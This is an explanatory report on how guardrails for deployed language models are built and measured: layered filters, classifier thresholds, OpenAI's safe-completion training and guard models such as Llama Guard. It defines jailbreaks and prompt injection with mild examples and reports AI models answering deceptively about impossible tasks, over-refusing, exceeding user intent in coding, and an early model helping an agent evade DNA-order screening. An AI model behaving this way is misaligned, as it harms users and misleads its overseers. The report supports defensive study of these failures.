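# Guardrails for deployed language models: how they are built, how well they work, and how developers decide what a release needs

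## What a guardrail is and where it sits in a product

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text one fragment at a time. Companies offer these models as chatbots, as assistants inside other products, and as agents, which can also take actions such as running code or sending email. A guardrail is any measure that limits what a model says or does once people can use it. Some guardrails are part of the model, which its developer (the company that trains it) has trained to decline certain requests. Others are filters, written rules or account restrictions around the model. A deployer, a business that builds a product on a developer's model, can add its own guardrails.

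"Safeguard" is a common synonym for "guardrail". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safeguard as a "protective measure intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm".

### Two usages

Researchers disagree about how much the word "guardrail" covers. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) uses it narrowly, for an algorithm that takes a model's input or output and decides whether to act on it, for instance by stopping a request, and treats training as something separate. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) uses it more narrowly still, for a separate step G that turns the model's answer into what the user receives, written G(M(x)) for a model M and prompt x. This separation lets researchers measure the filter without considering how the model generates text. In an October 2025 overview of its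 safety work, OpenAI also lists blocklists and automated systems as "new guardrails" and puts training methods under another heading.

Other authors count training as a way to build guardrails. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, write that guardrails can be built into the model through training or placed around it through prompts, monitors and runtime rules. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) likewise lists training among the existing methods. The rest of this report uses this broader definition. A developer deciding whether a model is ready for release has to consider the trained behaviour and the filters together, and a user who gets a refusal often cannot tell whether training or a filter produced it.

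### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a hardware shop runs a shopping assistant on a developer's model. A customer signs in and asks which of the cleaning products in last month's order are dangerous to use together. Few AI products have all the layers described below, and the sequence varies, but one that had them all would handle the question roughly as follows.

The first guardrails apply to the customer's account, before the service has seen a question. The service may have an estimate of the customer's age, a record of past violations or proof that the customer passed some vetting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of three models named Sol, Terra and Luna, describes tighter limits on sexual content and gore for ChatGPT users whom the company believes to be under 18. It also describes trusted access, which reserves the most sensitive cybersecurity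 and biology abilities for trusted defenders. With a later model, GPT-6 Astra, account information also affects how the model itself behaves. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

Next, the software places a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer or deployer, in front of the customer's message. The shop's instructions might be to discuss only products the shop sells and to direct anyone with symptoms of poisoning to an emergency line. The developer or deployer writes the prompt before the customer arrives, so it covers only what they foresaw. The prompt is also more text for the model to read, and nothing in the prompt itself forces the model to comply.

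An input classifier then checks the message. A classifier is a smaller automated system that labels a request or an answer as allowed or not. If it is itself a language model trained for that job, it is called a guard model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions that the company runs several classifiers at once on its Claude models, each for a particular harm. An input classifier has the wording of the request but no answer to judge. It also has no direct evidence of intent, since a careful parent and a poisoner could type the same question about cleaning products.

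Next, the model receives the system prompt and the conversation so far. Its training influences whether it answers, declines or answers in part. Developers commonly reward answers that human raters prefer, and they also train the model on simulated attacks so that it learns to resist them. The model cannot verify what customers say about themselves, and it usually has no record of what they asked elsewhere. OpenAI ran its tests for disallowed content on GPT-5.6 with the outer safeguards switched off to find out how much the training achieves on its own.

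An output classifier checks the model's answer, so it can block a harmful reply to an innocent-looking question or allow a harmless reply, such as a warning to keep two bottles apart, to an alarming one. It cannot account for what the reader will do with the text or what other information the reader has already collected. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity and can intervene while the model is still generating an answer.

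Tool permissions control which actions the model can take. The assistant has to look up the order before it can answer, so this check often runs before the customer receives anything. The shop's rules might let the model read this customer's orders, require confirmation before any refund, and deny access to everyone else's records. These rules apply however the customer or the model words the request. They don't test whether an action is wise, so a permitted refund can still be a mistake. Sandboxing goes further and cuts an agent off from outside systems, for example by denying it internet access.

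People and programs review the logs hours or weeks after the customer has received the answer. They can compare conversations and accounts, which matters for detecting misuse that looks innocent one message at a time. Anthropic summarises single interactions and then analyses the summaries for account-level patterns, such as an automated influence campaign. It also advises deployers to store an ID with each call to the model and to consider assigning IDs to users, so that they can trace violations.

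Developers stack layers in the hope that one will stop what another misses, which Bengio and colleagues call defence-in-depth. Their definition specifies independent layers. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, 1% get through both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss the same requests. Independence is hard to get. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that the filters tested caught requests the model refused more reliably than those it answered, and that combining filters helped little because they tended to miss the same requests.

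### Two errors and a threshold

A guardrail produces a false positive when it blocks a harmless request or answer, and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. When the model itself declines something it should have answered, the usual term is over-refusal.

Many classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold at which the system acts. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic chose a cautious setting for its model Claude Fable 5, whose filters deliberately blocked a wide "safety margin" of probably harmless requests.

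A better classifier can miss fewer forbidden outputs while also blocking fewer permitted ones, but for some rules no classifier can eliminate both errors. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output and permissive if it passes every permitted one. A guard can be sound by blocking everything or permissive by blocking nothing. They prove that, for a model that can produce any string of text, a computable guard can be both only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always correctly determine whether a text breaks it. This is because a perfect guard would itself provide such an algorithm.

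A program can always check whether a text contains a banned phrase, but no program can correctly predict, for every piece of code, what it will do when run. Any guard enforcing a rule about what code does will therefore misjudge infinitely many texts, and if it blocks every forbidden text, it must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

The theorem covers possible texts, including ones nobody will ever write, so it doesn't set a minimum error rate for ordinary use. In practice, Amer and colleagues want a policy to state an acceptable rate for each kind of error, the conditions of use and type of attacker that this rate assumes, and who will review mistakes. They also show that a monitor that can observe and stop every action of a running program can exactly enforce a ban on named actions. This is a reason to control an agent through its permissions where possible, instead of judging the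 text of each request in advance.

### When harm is rare

When harmful conversations are rare, most of a filter's flags can be wrong even if its error rates are low. If a service has one million conversations a day and 10 are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest will flag 9.5 harmful conversations and about 500 harmless ones on an average day. About 2% of its flags will be correct.

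The table adds two other thresholds for the same filter, again with invented figures.

| Threshold | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Caught per day (of 10) | False alarms per day | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 0.5% | 9.9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.05% | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |
| High | 70% | 0.005% | 7 | 50 | 12% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches one more harmful conversation every two and a half days but adds 4,500 false alarms a day. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a missed conversation could lead to.

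Real rates of harm vary by category, and some are low. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the model generate new responses in a sample of past ChatGPT conversations and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. Over a million such turns, a filter with the middle row's error rates would catch about 82 of the 86 violations and raise the same 500 false alarms, so around 14% of its flags would be correct.

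Test results can overstate how many of a guardrail's flags will be correct in use, because test sets usually contain a far larger share of harmful messages than real traffic does. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, evaluated a commercial text-safety service on 2,332 synthetic messages, about half of them harmful. On the English messages about social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), the service caught 92.5% of the harmful messages and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones, so 95.7% of its flags were correct. Tuzhykov's cautious low estimate of the share of correct flags was 49.9% for traffic in which 10% of messages are harmful, and 8.3% for traffic in which 1% are. A company other than the vendor commissioned the study, but all the messages were machine-written, and the service did worse on a small set written by a different model family from the rest.

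The response to a flag should depend on how often flags are wrong. If the service in the first example closed an account after every flag, it would shut out more than 50 innocent users for each guilty one. A flag this unreliable justifies a closer look, or a response that does little harm to an innocent user. A second, slower check is practical because it has to cover 510 conversations instead of a million. If it dismissed 98% of the false flags and kept 95% of the true ones, about 10 false and 9 true flags would remain, few enough for people to read.

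Developers grade their responses in this way. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer. Anthropic stops the model from responding entirely only in a narrow set of cases, and terminates accounts only in severe ones. OpenAI lets users retry prompts on a less capable model when GPT-5.6's safeguards interfere. If one harmful answer that gets through could contribute to mass casualties, a developer may reasonably refuse at a 2% chance of harm, though refusing one answer is a much milder step than reporting the user to the police.

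### Terms for misuse and attack

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to produce output its guardrails should have stopped. For example, a pupil might find a wording that makes an AI homework tutor print the full solution when its instructions are to give only hints. If the same wording works on nearly every exercise, it is a universal jailbreak. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks because a single discovery works for a whole domain of harmful requests.

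In a prompt injection, the unwanted instructions come from material that an agent reads while working for a user. A recipe page might contain a hidden line telling AI assistants to call the dish the best in the world, and an agent asked for a neutral summary might obey. The user has done nothing wrong, so checks on the user's account or message do little to help.

A request or ability is dual use if it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. The customer's question about cleaning products is an example, because the answer prevents accidents but also identifies a hazard.

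Uplift is the help a model gives a malicious person beyond what they could get elsewhere. The method for measuring it works equally well on harmless tasks. For example, researchers could ask two groups of beginners to repair a bicycle gear, giving both groups a search engine but only one group the model. The difference in their success would be the model's uplift. A model that only repeats information found in any library may provide very little uplift.

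### Two senses of a model's limits

Developers who speak of a model's limits may mean how much harm it could help someone do, or where it is unreliable. Bengio and colleagues make a related distinction between malicious use, in which someone intends the harm, and malfunction, in which the system does not work as its developer or user intended.

Anthropic gives an example of each. Before the 2024 US election, it worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, to learn when Claude might give outdated information. It responded to this unreliability with a banner that sent people with election questions to authoritative sources. Tests also showed that a tool that lets Claude operate a computer had the dangerous ability to help people produce and distribute spam. Before launch, Anthropic built new detection methods and an option to disable the tool for accounts that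 showed signs of misuse.

Both limits can appear in one model. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and it reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. In the same system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended in coding tasks more often than its predecessor did, though still rarely. Confirmation steps and narrow permissions help more with this second problem than a filter for malicious requests, which does little when the user's request is legitimate.

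Progress can also push the two limits in opposite directions. A model that makes fewer mistakes needs less supervision in a shop or a clinic, but that reliability may also make it more useful to someone planning an attack. Developers know both limits imperfectly at release. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Each of the following cases therefore raises the question of how a developer should set restrictions based on what it knows about a model's dangerous abilities and its unreliability.

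## GPT-5: training the model to give safe answers instead of refusals

With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI changed how it trains models to handle risky requests. Its earlier ChatGPT models had learned to class each request as allowed or forbidden, then answer in full or decline. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as the safety policy permits, even if that means answering only part of a question. The company calls such an answer a safe completion.

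### How a model learns to decline

A model trained only to continue text does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers usually train it to refuse in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model sample requests with good responses, such as a polite refusal to give bomb-making instructions, and adjust it so that similar responses become more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, an automated grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of response that score well more frequent. The grader may be trained on human ratings, or it may be another language model applying written criteria.

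Refusal training rewards a model for choosing correctly between complying with a risky request and refusing it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this works for openly malicious requests but is brittle for others, because it teaches the model when to refuse rather than what makes an answer unsafe.

Their main example is a question about the electrical equipment needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. They gave o3, a refusal-trained OpenAI model that preceded GPT-5, two wordings of the same request. One read like an engineering exercise, and o3 supplied calculations and a parts list. The other began with how to light the charge, and o3 refused in one line. A fireworks technician or someone building a bomb could have sent either version.

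If the model can only answer or refuse, the developer has to choose which error to accept on dual-use subjects such as virology. Refusing all virology questions would turn away students and researchers, but answering every one that looks legitimate would sometimes give dangerous details to someone hiding their purpose.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI had already tried to improve its models' judgement by teaching them the rules themselves. It published this method, called deliberative alignment, in December 2024 and used it for o1 and o3. Both are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

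Yuan and colleagues describe the procedure, which GPT-5's training also builds on. Each training request belongs to a safety category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, and each category has a written specification of what is and isn't safe. OpenAI places the specification before the request, tells a reasoning model to consult it, and records the resulting chain of thought and answer. A second model, also given the specification, helps to filter out examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the specification from the remaining examples and trains the new model on them, so that it learns to recall the relevant specification and reason about it without being shown it.

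o3, the model that gave the two fireworks answers, was trained this way. For the blunter wording, its chain of thought included a rule against helping people make or use weapons and ended with the conclusion that it had to refuse. For the technical wording, the published part of its reasoning handled the question as a design calculation. Teaching the model the policy had not solved the problem, because the policy for illicit behaviour was mostly about what the user seemed to be asking for, and the model still had to choose between complying and refusing.

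### The safe-completion reward

OpenAI changed both training stages for GPT-5. The fine-tuning examples now show three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests directly. If the policy restricts a subject without banning it, the model gives general guidance and leaves out operational detail. If it cannot safely give even partial help, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

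In the reinforcement learning stage, graders give each response two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score *s* is 1 for a response that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for minor or borderline ones. The helpfulness score *h* is high if the response does what the user asked, but it can also be high if the response serves the user's underlying goals in another way, for instance through a well-explained refusal with useful alternatives. The reward is the product of the two:

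*r* = *h* × *s*

The table applies this formula to four possible answers to the fireworks question. The scores are invented.

| Response | Safety *s* | Helpfulness *h* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculations and parts list | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| One-line refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with one detail it should have left out | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Refusal that directs the user to standards and manufacturers' data | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

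Refusal training would have given the top score to either the full answer or the one-line refusal, depending on how the grader classified the request, but here both score poorly. Multiplying the scores means that a severe violation earns nothing, however helpful the answer is. If the scores were added, a severely unsafe but very helpful answer (0 + 1) would earn as much as a safe but useless one (1 + 0).

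Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly obeying the policy, but under their formula a violation cancels the whole reward only if it brings *s* down to 0. An answer with a minor violation that scored *s* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.9 would earn 0.72, more than any fully compliant answer in the table. How closely the model follows the policy therefore depends on how much the safety grader lowers *s* for small violations.

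OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old version, the model had to refuse any request that sought advice on wrongdoing or too closely resembled one that did. The new test is whether the response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". The model can now answer a question about the methods car thieves use with a broad overview of well-known techniques. The user's stated intent still matters. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

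GPT-5 declined to give figures when the fireworks question was worded technically. It directed the user to safety standards, licensed professionals and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template without numbers. o3 gave more, so a legitimate technician who wanted a quick calculation would be worse off with GPT-5. Safe completions can make a model more restrictive on some questions and more forthcoming on others.

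Other developers and researchers have taken similar approaches. Yuan and colleagues note that when Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it reported preferring responses that were both compliant and more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to steer a model's internal activity while it answers, so that it still refuses but gives a more explanatory and constructive refusal.

### Comparisons with refusal training

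In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, changing only the method of safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Because o3 and GPT-5 Thinking also differ in architecture, data and general ability, the controlled comparison is better evidence of the effect of safe-completion training.

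The test used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT, and each model answered every request four times. A reasoning model classified the requests as benign, dual-use or malicious and marked each answer safe or unsafe. It then rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer and left the safety of answers to benign and malicious requests about the same. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use requests and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three types, with gains of 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones.

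The large helpfulness gain on malicious requests needs careful interpretation. On the rating scale, a bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety information scores 2, and a refusal with concrete alternatives that advance the user's goal can score 3. A model trained to add safety information or alternatives to its refusals will therefore gain points even if few users wanted them. The graders also applied the same OpenAI policy that had guided the training.

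To check the results independently, the researchers had people compare pairs of answers to 2,000 of the requests, all about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which answer, and assessed safety without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Human reviewers' judgement | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
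|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. The reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when they weighed safety and helpfulness together. Given these human ratings, the helpfulness gain is unlikely to just reflect OpenAI's grading criteria. The safety gain in the controlled pair is small, and Yuan and colleagues describe the two versions as matched on safety.

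The remaining failures also became less severe. A separate grader, without access to the policy, rated each unsafe answer by how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. The safe-completion models' failures were more often rated low or negligible. On malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the controlled model produced slightly more unsafe answers than its refusal-trained counterpart, though the researchers think the additional failures were probably minor. One would expect this pattern from a reward that penalises small breaches lightly, although other explanations are possible.

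The researchers also tested the models on 620 requests related to biological risks. In the controlled pair, safety was equal and helpfulness rose by about half a point. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7% could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so they don't show how often either model gave a dangerous one.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 Thinking met its threshold for "High" capability, which was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

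GPT-5's faster, non-reasoning model had mixed results. It did significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, on requests for illicit help, which OpenAI attributes to safe completions. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI judged the failures on sexual content to be of low severity. Resistance to known jailbreaks barely changed. On jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, the faster model gave a safe response 93.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for GPT-4o.

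### Measuring over-refusal

Developers measure a model's over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests it declines. XSTest and OR-Bench, two widely used test sets from 2024, contain harmless requests with alarming wording, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes over-refusal as a side effect of stronger safety training and measures it together with harmful compliance, so that an improvement in one cannot hide a decline in the other.

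Newer tests are more varied. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces XSB, a set of single requests, and MS-XSB, a set of longer conversations. In one example, a model refuses a harmless translation. In another, a model follows several instructions during a language lesson and then refuses one that is just as safe. Single-message tests would miss that inconsistency.

Safe completions make over-refusal harder to count. A response that omits a necessary figure or adds a lecture doesn't count as a refusal, but it can be nearly as useless to someone with a good reason to ask. The 1-to-4 helpfulness scale in Yuan and colleagues' study captures some of this loss. Tests that use clearly harmless questions also measure little of the loss to people with legitimate uses for dual-use information, such as the fireworks technician.

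OpenAI's most recent results are for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra does better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the two combined. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary or judgemental caveats. Outside measurements would make this finding more convincing, because OpenAI designed both the training and the tests.

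### Results from later models

Progress since GPT-5 has been uneven across subjects. OpenAI tests its models, without any safeguards outside the model, on difficult conversations based on cases that its existing models handled poorly. The scores it published with GPT-5.6 in July 2026 show the share of responses from successive reasoning models that did not break the relevant policy.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
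|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 95.5% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Hate | 80.8% | 92.7% | 94.3% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| Gore | 80.0% | 87.7% | 83.1% | 80.0% | 70.8% |

The gore category covers graphic descriptions, not help with violence. The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, scored about 60% on it. Because the test cases were chosen to be hard, these failure rates are far higher than in ordinary use. After simulating ordinary traffic, OpenAI predicted that Sol would break the sexual-content policy in 0.07% of turns, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. It also predicted that poor responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

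OpenAI still trains its models to refuse outright when the possible harm is severe. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Astra's system card, OpenAI now uses "safe completion rate" as its main measure for everyday categories, but it still counts refusals when testing resistance to attackers seeking biological or cyber help.

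These gains do not necessarily carry over to later models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and that the company responded by adjusting their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests.

SecureBio, an independent organisation that assesses biological risks from AI, found a more striking regression shortly before the release. One test in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) asks an agent to evade the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. With the biological classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, while an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%.

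In some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and continued to help. This resembles a safe completion and reduces the immediate danger, but SecureBio points out that the same help could work for a harmful sequence. When the method itself is dangerous, refusing is better than giving general guidance. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on this test before OpenAI released the model on November 17.

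### Training and the other layers

A trained guardrail needs no second model to check each request, though a reasoning model uses some computation to consider the policy before it answers. Training also lets the model adjust how much detail it gives, whereas a separate classifier such as Llama Guard, described in the next section, only labels text as safe or unsafe. Training can also affect behaviour more than a system prompt does. After an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in 2025, OpenAI withdrew that version and changed the system prompt of the version still in use. For GPT-5, it trained the model directly against flattery, because prompts are easy to change but have "a more limited impact" on what a model writes.

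Training can also address unreliability that a filter for harmful content would not detect. OpenAI gave GPT-5 Thinking tasks it could not complete, such as coding without the necessary network access, and rewarded it for admitting this. When the researchers then asked about images they had removed, GPT-5 Thinking answered deceptively 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3. On impossible coding tasks, the rate was 17% for GPT-5 Thinking and 47% for o3.

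The main objection to relying on training is that the same model both writes the answer and checks whether it is safe. A prompt that disguises the user's intent may therefore draw out a harmful answer and also prevent the model from flagging it. Developers rely on defence-in-depth to catch such failures, and it worked in SecureBio's test. Every version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its production safeguards blocked all the requests, while the early version without classifiers helped with nearly all of them. This is more encouraging than Karne's finding that filters mostly catch what the model already refuses, but it comes from a single test in a field where OpenAI has concentrated its defences.

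SecureBio warns that attackers could use a jailbreak to get past the classifiers in the outer layers, and that OpenAI could switch the classifiers off for users with trusted access. In either case, the model's training would have to prevent the harm. Training offers less protection once people can download a model, because they can retrain it to remove the refusals.

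## Llama Guard: a second model that checks what goes in and out

In December 2023, Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that labels other models' conversations as safe or unsafe. Anyone can download it and run it beside any chatbot, so a deployer can add this guardrail without help from the chatbot's developer. That isn't possible with the kind of training OpenAI gave GPT-5.

Companies already offered moderation services, mostly designed for comments and posts written by people. Inan, Upasani and colleagues objected in *Llama Guard* (2023) that each service enforced one fixed policy, relied on a small model and didn't let customers retrain it. None treated judging a user's question and judging an AI's answer as separate tasks.

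### How Llama Guard classifies a conversation

Meta built Llama Guard from the smallest version of its Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and the required output format. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe". If it writes "unsafe", it adds a second line with the codes of the categories involved. Meta's own list has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning.

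In one of Meta's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard outputs "safe" when prompted to judge the user's message, so a filter that read only the question would have let this answer through. When prompted to judge the chatbot's reply, it outputs "unsafe" and the code for criminal planning.

Llama Guard also gives a score, which is the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as the first word of its answer. This works because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single fragment. If a violent scene in a story scores 0.3, a children's app with a threshold of 0.2 would block it, and a tool for crime writers with a threshold of 0.6 would allow it.

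For training data, Inan and colleagues took opening messages from a public Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model write both compliant and refusing answers. Meta's red team, staff who test models by attacking them, labelled 13,997 pairs of messages and answers, three quarters of which went into training. Only 89 messages in the full set concerned self-harm.

The researchers also deleted categories from the list in some training examples. If they deleted the category that an example violated, they changed the correct label to "safe". This taught the model to apply the list it is given, so a pharmacy can remove the category for controlled substances without retraining the model.

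Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with two existing services. Their measure summarises, across all thresholds, how much harmful content a classifier catches and what share of its flags are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation service | Google's Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own, users' messages | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own, chatbots' answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
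| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Meta's and OpenAI's classifiers each did best on the test that followed their own company's rules. All three classifiers did much worse on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations that none of them had been trained on. Llama Guard could adapt somewhat to other rules. Its score on OpenAI's set rose to 0.872 when two to four examples per category were added to its input. Its fine-tuning data was entirely in English. Inan and colleagues also warned that Llama Guard might be vulnerable to prompt injection.

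### Newer guard models

Later guard models cover more languages and handle disputed cases better. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team trained them on 1.19 million examples, about 85 times as many as Meta used for Llama Guard. The models cover 119 languages and dialects and add a third label, "controversial", for content that some deployers would allow and others would block. To find such content, the team trained some models on data with extra safe examples and others on data with extra unsafe ones, then applied the new label wherever their verdicts conflicted. A deployer can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe.

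A streaming version scores each fragment while the chatbot is still writing, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. Llama Guard was designed to judge a finished answer, so users either wait for the check or see text that the guard may later reject. The Qwen team reports that streaming reduces accuracy by a modest amount.

On seven English tests of users' messages, the largest Qwen3Guard averaged 90.0 on the 100-point F1 scale, which combines the share of harmful messages caught with the share of flags that are correct. Llama Guard 3 averaged 79.4, and the newer and larger Llama Guard 4 averaged 75.9. But Qwen3Guard has a strict mode and a loose mode, and the Qwen team counted whichever did better on each test. A deployer has to pick one, and either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competitor called PolyGuard. On one test, strict mode scored 91.4 and loose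 mode 76.0, while on ToxicChat strict mode scored 68.9 and loose mode 82.8. Much of a guard model's score therefore depends on how closely its threshold for harm matches the one used by the people who labelled the test.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is more flexible still. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the deployer writes a policy and the model reasons about how it applies to each text. A games forum could write its own definition of cheating and start enforcing it the same day. *CourtGuard* (2026) used the smaller of the two versions as a comparison, with the policy in the developer message and the conversation to be judged in the user message. The model returned its reasoning and then a verdict, which a reviewer can check against the policy.

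This flexibility has drawbacks. The larger version has 117 billion parameters, though it uses only 5.1 billion at a time. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* page recommends the 21-billion-parameter version where speed matters. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets still do better on complex tasks. A written policy is most useful for new risks, before anyone has collected thousands of examples.

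*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning raises overall accuracy but can reduce the share of harmful content caught at thresholds that allow very few false positives. Services where harm is rare need those thresholds, because otherwise most of the content they flag would be harmless.

Some developers have looked for a compromise. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard with a fixed category list that a deployer can adjust by adding a policy at run time. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a model trained on written reasoning that outputs only labels once deployed, which saves time.

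A deployer that needs the shortest delays can use a simple classifier instead of a large guard model. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) converted each request into 384 numbers representing its meaning and gave these to such a classifier. They report that the filter caught 95.9% of harmful requests and took 37.6 milliseconds, compared with 255 for Llama Guard 2. However, they had to lower its threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 to catch one type of disguised request, and a threshold that low is likely to block more harmless requests.

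### Combining checks in a product

General harm categories don't cover most of what a business wants from its chatbot. Llama Guard would not flag a bank's assistant for writing poems or giving reassuring medical advice. Deployers therefore add topic rules, format checks, and lists of permitted tasks.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from 2023, lets a deployer write topic rules. The deployer gives examples of how users might raise a subject such as medical advice and specifies the steps to follow. When a message resembles the examples, the toolkit follows those steps instead of leaving the reply to the chatbot. It can also send messages and answers to a guard model such as Llama Guard.

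Format checks are ordinary code that might, for example, reject an answer the next program cannot read. *SoK*, a review of guardrails against jailbreaks (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), mentions a tool that finds phone numbers and email addresses by their pattern. Such checks are fast and predictable, but they miss anything that doesn't fit the pattern.

A deployer can list what its assistant may do (an allowlist) or what it may not do (a blocklist). Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, compared the two at Uber. They wrote and collected 2,180 messages for four imaginary assistants for office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. Some were attacks, and others were reasonable requests sent to the wrong assistant, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking assistant. One language model judged all the messages under different instructions. The table leaves out messages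 that mixed legitimate and forbidden requests.

| Instructions to the classifier | Overall accuracy | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 85.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Blocklist | 71.2% | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Allowlist | 93.2% | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist, revised after a review of errors | 95.9% | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
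| Allowlist and blocklist | 94.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

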